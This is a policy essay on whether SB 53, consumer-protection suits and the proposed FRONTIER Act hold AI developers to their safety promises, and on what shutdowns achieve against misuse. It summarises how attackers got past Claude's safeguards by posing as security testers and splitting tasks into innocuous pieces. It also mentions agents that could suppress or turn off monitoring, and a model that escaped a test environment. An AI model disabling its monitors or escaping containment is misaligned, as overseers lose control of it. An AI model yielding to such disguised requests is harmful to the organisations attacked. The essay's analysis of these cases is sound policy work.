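The version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside organisations that assess catastrophic risk from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General. The final law protects only employees, so an outside tester who finds a false claim may have to choose between staying silent and breaking a confidentiality agreement.

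One of the first public accusations under SB 53 came in February 2026, *Fortune* reported. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the group read the framework as requiring any model with that rating to have safeguards against acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The two sides largely agreed on what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what the framework required.

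### Deception claims against AI companies

Consumer-protection law is much older than SB 53 and applies to everything a company tells its customers, including advertisements. The FTC can act against a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision.

News of an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic broke on 30 September 2026, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a report by Axios, describes demands of more than 50 pages each. The FTC asked for documents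 on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. With these, its staff could compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors that day. A demand for evidence is not an accusation, and the agency may conclude that neither company deceived anyone.

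Even if the FTC proves deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order that forbids further deception and can seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the settlement. A first case against an AI developer might matter mainly because it would expose the company to large penalties for later false statements.

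Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users.

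California's case relates more closely to safety frameworks. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and sued on 16 November. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

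Boone mentions no claim under SB 53. The state had concluded that the attack fell below that law's reporting threshold, so Bonta may find nuisance and deception easier to argue. If he wins, California will have addressed the incident more through general laws that don't mention AI than through the law it wrote for frontier developers.

Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, citing its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. He would have had less to cite if OpenAI had published neither, and other developers may consider this when they decide how much to disclose.

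Consumer law is also limited when misuse harms people who didn't rely on the developer's safety claims. A hospital whose computers are attacked by a criminal using a chatbot may never have been the developer's customer or read those claims. The FTC would find it easier to argue that a business bought access because the developer exaggerated its safeguards.

### Annual audits and licensed verifiers

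The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have an independent auditor check each year whether it had complied with the law's publication and safety requirements, and to publish the audit report with redactions. An auditor could check a promised test against the date in the company's records. But a company could pass the audit by keeping a vague promise.

The bill would therefore give very large developers a second kind of examiner, called an independent verification organisation. The Office of Rep. Trahan says this organisation would continuously assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, its report could lead to an emergency order.

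The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to measure. One verifier might decide that faster drug research justifies a small chance that the model helps someone cause a pandemic, and another might disagree after seeing the same test results. The definition at least requires someone outside the company to make the judgement, whereas SB 53 leaves it to the developer.

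Because the bill's penalties would accrue daily, a developer that ignored a requirement for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. Under SB 53, it would owe at most $1 million if a court counted this as a single violation. State attorneys general who chose to take part could also seek the federal penalties, so a company could not rely on a sympathetic federal administration to ignore the violation.

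Each developer would hire its own verifier, so a verifier that wants to keep a valuable client has a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to limit this by having an Under Secretary of Commerce license the verifiers, banning material misrepresentations in their reports, and calling for Congress's audit office to study their independence every year.

Finding enough qualified people may be just as difficult. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies some means to check them. It concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory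 group has joined OpenAI.

### How companies kept their voluntary promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models and protect model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%.

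A company may protect its weights well and say little about how, so a low score does not prove that it broke its promise. But the public could not tell such a company from one that had done nothing. The study recommends that companies making commitments also publish evidence that others can verify.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, which grades a wider range of practices, gave none of the eight companies it covered more than a C+. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its graders may expect more than an industry body would.

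These ratings say a good deal about how much companies disclose and how demanding their plans are, but much less about whether staff follow them. The easiest failures to document concern timing. Several occurred in 2025, before SB 53 took effect:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its first model card on 16 April, 22 days later. It described the early release as experimental.
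- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI missed its own May deadline for a revised safety framework and published one on 20 August. It published a model card for Grok 4 the same day, six weeks after releasing the model.

Under SB 53, a six-week delay for a covered model would now be easy to prove, because a court would only have to compare two dates. The GPT-4.1 case would be harder to prove, because the law applies to models above a computing threshold and companies rarely publish how much computing they used. Calling a public release experimental does not exempt it from SB 53.

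### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether a detailed safety statement was accurate comes from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face attack. In 2026 it repeatedly reviewed the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its safety framework. One section of these reports covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can no longer manage the risks. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in that section of the February report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing.

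Anthropic allowed a much closer review for the August report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They also read a private version of the report. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free for the work.

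In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it also considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

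The number mattered because Anthropic's framework has an early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had published its report, and the disputed sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but readers would not have learned how close that estimate was to two. Even if SB 53 covered the sentence, a California court would probably not find a violation, because the company could argue that it had reported its best estimate in good faith. METR was useful here because it could identify a misleading emphasis that would be hard to punish.

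METR also made its own estimate for October, when Anthropic had newer models. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. If experts with this much access cannot narrow the range, a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had crossed a threshold of two on a particular date.

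Readers could not check METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including measures of progress during model development, estimates of improvements in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help competitors move faster. That is a sensible worry, since a faster race could increase the risk, but the same details could also embarrass the company.

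METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and where they affected METR's conclusions, so readers could see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. Anthropic had more control over an earlier review of a different section of the August report. It could have vetoed publication entirely, though it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

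The company also limited what METR could investigate. It could refuse individual requests, and midway through the investigation it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

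Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would have a legal right to the records, so a developer could not drop an awkward check halfway through. But the developer would pay the verifier, whereas it did not pay METR. Having companies pay fees to the government, and the government choose the verifiers, would avoid both problems, though the government would need enough expertise to choose well.

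Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in her own newsletter that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, based on the October assessment and the company's framework. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The timing suggests that outside review may have helped Anthropic reach this conclusion, but its staff were studying the same evidence and might have reached it anyway.

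### Whether the law rewards vague promises

The main argument for requiring publication is that it makes a developer's safety promises legally binding. Before 2026, The Midas Project could have embarrassed OpenAI by pointing to a broken promise, but California had no specific law for enforcing a safety framework. Under SB 53, the same accusation could lead the Attorney General to sue.

The main objection is that a company can avoid this danger by promising less. OpenAI faced the accusation because its framework had linked a specific capability to specific safeguards. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the group would have had little to compare with the company's conduct. Anthropic's statement contained a number, which likewise allowed METR to challenge it.

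California has tried a similar approach. A 2003 state law required commercial websites that collected personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, but left most of the substance to the companies. Many wrote long, broad policies that allowed them to do almost anything with the data. In 2018, the state added rights that company policies could not override, such as the right to have a business delete personal information. The comparison is loose because safety frameworks address rare disasters rather than individual customers, but it suggests that a duty to keep promises works better alongside rules about what the promises must contain.

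New York's demand for detail, the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements and the EU's rule that companies justify the risk they accept all make vague answers riskier, because a regulator can reject them. The European Commission can also fine companies for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

If officials set minimum requirements for safety statements, they may choose tests that soon become outdated, and companies may do only what the rules demand. A practical compromise would be to require companies to publish a few facts that any reader can check, such as the test result that would stop a release. Companies would still choose that threshold themselves.

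### Whether companies weakened their frameworks

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally when it revised its framework in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the hypothesis that binding rules encourage vague promises, but the company gave competition as its reason. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense while rivals were racing ahead.

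The revision may not have changed Anthropic's duties in California. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. The company described its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise to pause, as voluntary. A developer that does this can put modest commitments in the document the state enforces and more ambitious ones in a policy it can change freely. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still cover the voluntary policy, but a developer's duty to follow its own framework might not.

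Anthropic kept revising the policy during 2026. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to its rules on redaction and outside review. The number of revisions does not indicate whether they made the policy stricter or looser.

Companies also loosened their commitments before the law existed. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the option to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection. The timing of a single revision therefore cannot show that SB 53 caused it. A better test would compare each commitment made by every covered company before and after January 2026, and check whether developers not covered by the law changed theirs in the same way.

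## What the duties do and do not prevent when AI is misused

Some customers will misuse a developer's models even if the developer keeps every published promise and can stop the models within minutes. How much harm the two duties prevent depends on how soon the developer notices the misuse and whether the attacker needs that developer's model.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The Chinese state sponsored the group, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

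The attackers got Claude's help by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing clients' defences, and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. It also hindered the attackers at times, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

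The false story went undetected long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, but the persistence of their activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so its total length is unknown.

### What the attackers had finished before the cut-off

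Without a start date, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the detection time, the first part of the delay before a cut-off. But the company did publish examples of how long the attackers' tasks took, which indicate how fast a cut-off would have had to be:

- Finding a weakness and breaking in took Claude one to four hours, plus two to ten minutes of human review.
- Extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours, plus five to twenty minutes of human review.

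Together, these tasks took about 3 to 10.5 hours. A real intrusion would have taken longer because the attackers also had to move through the victim's network between tasks. Still, to prevent a theft at this pace, a developer would have to detect the attack, decide what to do and close the account within about a day.

Anthropic took up to ten days after the first detection to close the accounts. An account it found only on the tenth day could have stayed open for 240 hours after that first detection, enough time to run 22 of the slower sequences one after another. That is an upper limit, since Anthropic didn't say how active the remaining accounts were.

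The attackers had already taken data from some victims before they lost access to Claude. Anthropic found evidence that they had given other teams their continuing access to victims' networks. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so Anthropic's warning probably helped these victims more than the suspension did. The suspension may have protected some of the other targets, although the attackers might have failed there anyway.

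Some criminals work even faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an attacker who went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Suspension is more likely to prevent harm that takes long preparation. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Anthropic closed the account before the sites had built a real audience. They might never have found one, but the closure came before most of the possible harm.

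### What a shutdown can stop

Developers routinely suspend the accounts of users they catch misusing a model. In a study of attackers' methods, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse. The number of bans doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented or how many attackers Anthropic missed.

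Withdrawing a whole model also stops unidentified users from misusing it. This makes sense when a jailbreak works for anyone who learns it and the developer needs time to repair the safeguards. But it hinders only attackers who cannot get the same help elsewhere.

Suppose 200 people are using a jailbreak to prepare attacks, and the developer has identified 50 of them. Suspending accounts stops those 50 from using the model, while withdrawing the model stops all 200. But if 180 of them can switch to an equally useful model, withdrawal seriously hinders only the other 20, and every lawful customer loses service.

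The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 probably did little to prevent misuse, since Anthropic's tests found that other models could do what the reported jailbreak had unlocked. The company's threat report describes only one case of misuse on Fable or Mythos-class models, which was distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The other attackers used the cheaper Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which stayed online in June. The suspension might still have stopped misuse that Anthropic never saw, because the report covers only notable cases and Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the suspension began.

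### How misuse continues after a suspension

The simplest way around a ban is to open another account. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, including at least 1,500 headlines. After banning the accounts, Anthropic expected the operator to return, so it built detectors for the operator's habits instead of relying on a list of closed accounts. The operator had also written a program to schedule videos a month ahead, and closing the Claude accounts would not cancel those.

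Other attackers use somebody else's account. Businesses usually connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies which customer to bill. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the malicious requests with the owners' ordinary traffic. The activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14.

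Suspending the account behind a stolen key cuts off an innocent business. Cancelling only the stolen key and issuing a new one does less damage, but the developer first has to separate the thief's requests from the owner's. The thief may also have more keys, and this activist had built a tool to find and rotate them.

A ban cannot undo work that the attacker has already copied. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban on the consultant did not affect the system, because it ran on the agency's own computers with a different model. In Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group already had simulation tools that worked without Claude when Anthropic banned it.

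Trying to catch every attacker sooner would mean suspending more innocent people. The spies in the 2025 campaign posed as security testers, and real testers make many of the same requests. If a developer closed every account that made such requests, it would take a useful tool from the people who find and fix weaknesses.

### Open-weight models

A person who downloads a model's weights has no account for the developer to suspend, and the safeguards trained into the model may be weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the safeguards in Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also did not prevent it from attempting the cyberattacks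 that US and British government testers set.

How much this weakens a shutdown of a closed model depends on how far behind the open ones are. Recent estimates differ:

- General ability, best open-weight model: Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.
- General ability, best American open-weight model: Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on the same date.
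- Hacking ability, October 2026: Epoch AI estimated six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- Hacking ability, July 2026: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model is behind by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a set of general tests. The gap therefore grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

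It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed. But on Raschka's general measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, while in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Ergo was 175 days behind.

Whichever estimate is right, shutting down a leading closed model keeps its abilities from the public for months at most. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 4 November, 148 days later, anyone could download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score than Fable 5. If the June suspension had lasted until then, it would have done little to limit an attacker who could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, unless the attack depended on a skill at which Fable 5 was still better.

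Hacking could be such a skill. In July, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 test tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. In the government tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

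Open-weight models have improved since. In a study published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, according to Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*. A few months' delay can still help if defenders use it to find and fix the weaknesses that the next open model will be able to exploit.

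### The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot could not recall the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro once it published them, so it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training beforehand. It wanted to avoid adding to the hacking abilities already freely available through its open release. The company announced the cuts amid growing fears about AI-assisted hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

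Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, which measured how many real software flaws each model could exploit:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

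The cuts lowered the new model's score by 9.5 percentage points. Without them, it would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, so Moonshot removed about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. An attacker who wants the missing capability could use DeepSeek's model or train Kimi further on hacking material.

Even so, this measure has an advantage over any shutdown because it applies to every copy from the first day. A user who wants to restore the lost ability has to collect suitable material and pay for more training, which is harder than typing a jailbreak. But defenders also get a model that is slightly worse at finding and testing flaws.

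### Stolen weights and rival models

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the newest model rather than one several months old. The developer cannot stop the stolen copy, and shutting down its own copies would take the model away from lawful customers, including those who need it for defence. The shutdown duty is therefore nearly useless once the weights are stolen. Preventing theft and telling the authorities quickly when it happens matter far more.

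Stolen access is easier to deal with. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed. If the group had got in with a stolen key, Anthropic could have cut off its access by cancelling the key, because the weights would still have been on servers Anthropic controlled.

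Attackers can also use several companies' models. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences connected the software to a second model on a private network. Anthropic could close the Claude account but not stop the other model.

Developers can partly make up for this by warning one another. Anthropic discovered a covert political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to share such warnings, and if a company suspends an account without warning others, the problem may only move to a competitor.

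### Shutting down the chips

Since every copy of a model needs computing power, some researchers want to build the shutdown switch into the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If the licensor refused to authorise a chip, it would stop working whichever model it was running, so in principle this could stop stolen and open-weight models.

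Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank acknowledges that manufacturers would have to make them harder for determined attackers to bypass. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to cooperate so that all such chips included the mechanism. Otherwise, attackers could buy chips without it. They could also keep using older chips, which have no such licence.

For misuse, the small number of chips involved is a further difficulty. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion weights. If each takes up four bits, then:

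- 3 trillion weights × 4 bits = 12 trillion bits, or 1.5 terabytes
- 1.5 terabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes of memory per Nvidia H100 = about 19 chips

Servers usually hold eight of these chips, so three servers, with 24 chips in total, would be enough. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $48 an hour to rent. An authority would have to find those 24 chips among millions, and it could not tell from the chips alone whether somebody was using the model to attack a hospital or to summarise its records.

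A cloud company that rents out the chips is better placed to notice misuse and can cut off the customer without new hardware. But SB 1047's shutdown duty for computing clusters would not have covered this case, because it applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model.

Licences also take effect with a delay. If each one lasts 30 days and the chip can work offline until it expires, refusing to renew it stops the chip after 15 days on average. The espionage group needed only hours for a theft. Daily licences would act faster, but a network failure or an attack on the licensing system could then shut down lawful services within a day. Chip licences might be more useful against a large training run that lasts months than against a criminal who needs a few servers for an afternoon.

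### What publication contributes

A published safety framework can reduce misuse only by changing what people do, starting with the developer, because the document itself does not block any requests. A company that has to describe its safeguards may notice that it has none against a particular danger. If the company does not notice, a journalist or regulator who reads the framework can ask why the safeguard is missing.

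Customers can also use transparency reports to compare products. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one that outside testers found harder to jailbreak. But SB 53 does not require developers to use the same tests, so one company may report how many attacks succeeded while another describes its filters in general terms. The hospital would then learn little about which model was safer.

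The documents can also matter after an attack. If a developer reported in a system card that testers had bypassed the model's safeguards against hacking, but released the model anyway, a victim who sued could use the card as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. The victim would still have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness contributed to the harm. Fear of such a lawsuit could lead a company to fix the weakness before release, or to describe it less clearly.

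SB 53 may leave out much of the misuse that developers find. It probably does not cover the 2025 espionage campaign, because it excludes cyberattacks that people oversee, and people approved each move to an active attack. Anthropic published the case voluntarily. Even if the law had been in force, the company would probably not have had to cover such a campaign in its framework or report it as a critical safety incident.

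It is too early to tell whether mandatory publication changes safeguards or reduces misuse. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and neither it nor the similar laws in New York and Illinois require companies to publish how often people misuse their models. Counting banned accounts would not settle the question, because the count could rise from either more misuse or better detection.

Moonshot voluntarily cut the hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro after government testers published their findings about Kimi K3. This is only weak evidence that published findings lead developers to make their models harder to misuse, because Moonshot had other reasons to appear careful. Kimi K3 had also escaped from a test environment in August, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips.

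The other example is Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign. The company improved its filters because of its own investigation, before any reader could respond to the published report. Ten months later, Anthropic wrote that the attackers' method had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Publishing the report evidently did not stop the method from spreading, although it may have helped some organisations defend themselves.

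### Measures that act earlier

Both the espionage group and the activist with stolen keys did much of their damage before anyone cut them off. Measures that act before a harmful answer reaches the user avoid that delay.

A developer that tests a model's hacking ability before release can strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets access or hold the model back. The developer of an open-weight model can't reverse its release once the weights are out. Testing doesn't protect anyone if the developer ignores the results, and it may miss jailbreaks that attackers find by searching for far longer.

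Filters and refusals act on each request, so when they work, they stop misuse immediately. They are least reliable against attackers who disguise their purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building spying software, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the group split the work into smaller tasks.

A simple calculation shows why filters and account suspensions work better together. Suppose each harmful request has a 10% chance of getting through, independently of the others:

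- With ten attempts and no suspension, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.
- If the developer suspends the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.
- With 29 accounts and three attempts on each, it rises to 1 − 0.9⁸⁷, or more than 99.9%.

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers and developers both learn from earlier ones. The calculation still shows why a ban is much more useful when the attacker cannot easily open another account.

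Identity checks let a developer ban a person instead of an account and reserve the most dangerous abilities for approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They would make it harder to open 29 accounts, but they do little about a stolen key, because its use appears to come from an approved customer. Criminals can also steal a verified identity. The group that sought the unreleased Claude model tricked people into completing real identity checks on other services and then took over their sessions. Identity checks also reduce honest users' privacy and may exclude those without suitable documents.

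On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Existing customers keep their current models during a pause, whereas a shutdown could force hospitals and businesses to find replacements overnight. The company gives up revenue, and the public waits longer for any benefits of the new models.

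The pause does not affect models already on sale, including the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that people misused in nearly all the cases Anthropic described in September. Also, if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, attackers can use that one instead.

Delaying release is most valuable for open weights, because publication cannot be undone. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, it could have shut the model down for all users. A developer that looks for misuse during such an interval gets some of the benefit of a shutdown capability before publication ends that capability.

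### What each duty contributes against each kind of misuse

The table assumes that the developer's switch works and that its published statements are accurate.

| Misuse route | What the shutdown capability contributes | What publication contributes |
|---|---|---|
| An identified user of a hosted model | Stops further use of that account | Little, beyond showing whether the developer has a plan for such cases |
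| An undetected user of a hosted model | Nothing, unless the developer withdraws the whole model | May reveal that the developer's monitoring is weak |
| A banned user with new accounts | Stops each account once the developer finds it | May reveal that the developer does not check identities |
| A stolen API key | Stops the thief once the developer cancels the key, but may interrupt the owner's service | May reveal whether the developer looks for stolen keys |
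| A jailbreak that anyone can use | Stops all users while the developer repairs the safeguards, including lawful ones | Test results may expose the weakness before or at release |
| Data or software that the attacker has already copied | Nothing, though it may prevent further thefts | May supply evidence for a lawsuit |
| An open-weight model | Stops only the copies on the developer's own servers | Test results can warn defenders and put pressure on the developer before it publishes the weights |
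| Stolen weights | Nothing against the stolen copy | May reveal weak security before a theft |
| A rival company's model | Nothing, unless the rival also acts | Lets customers and regulators compare the two companies' safeguards |
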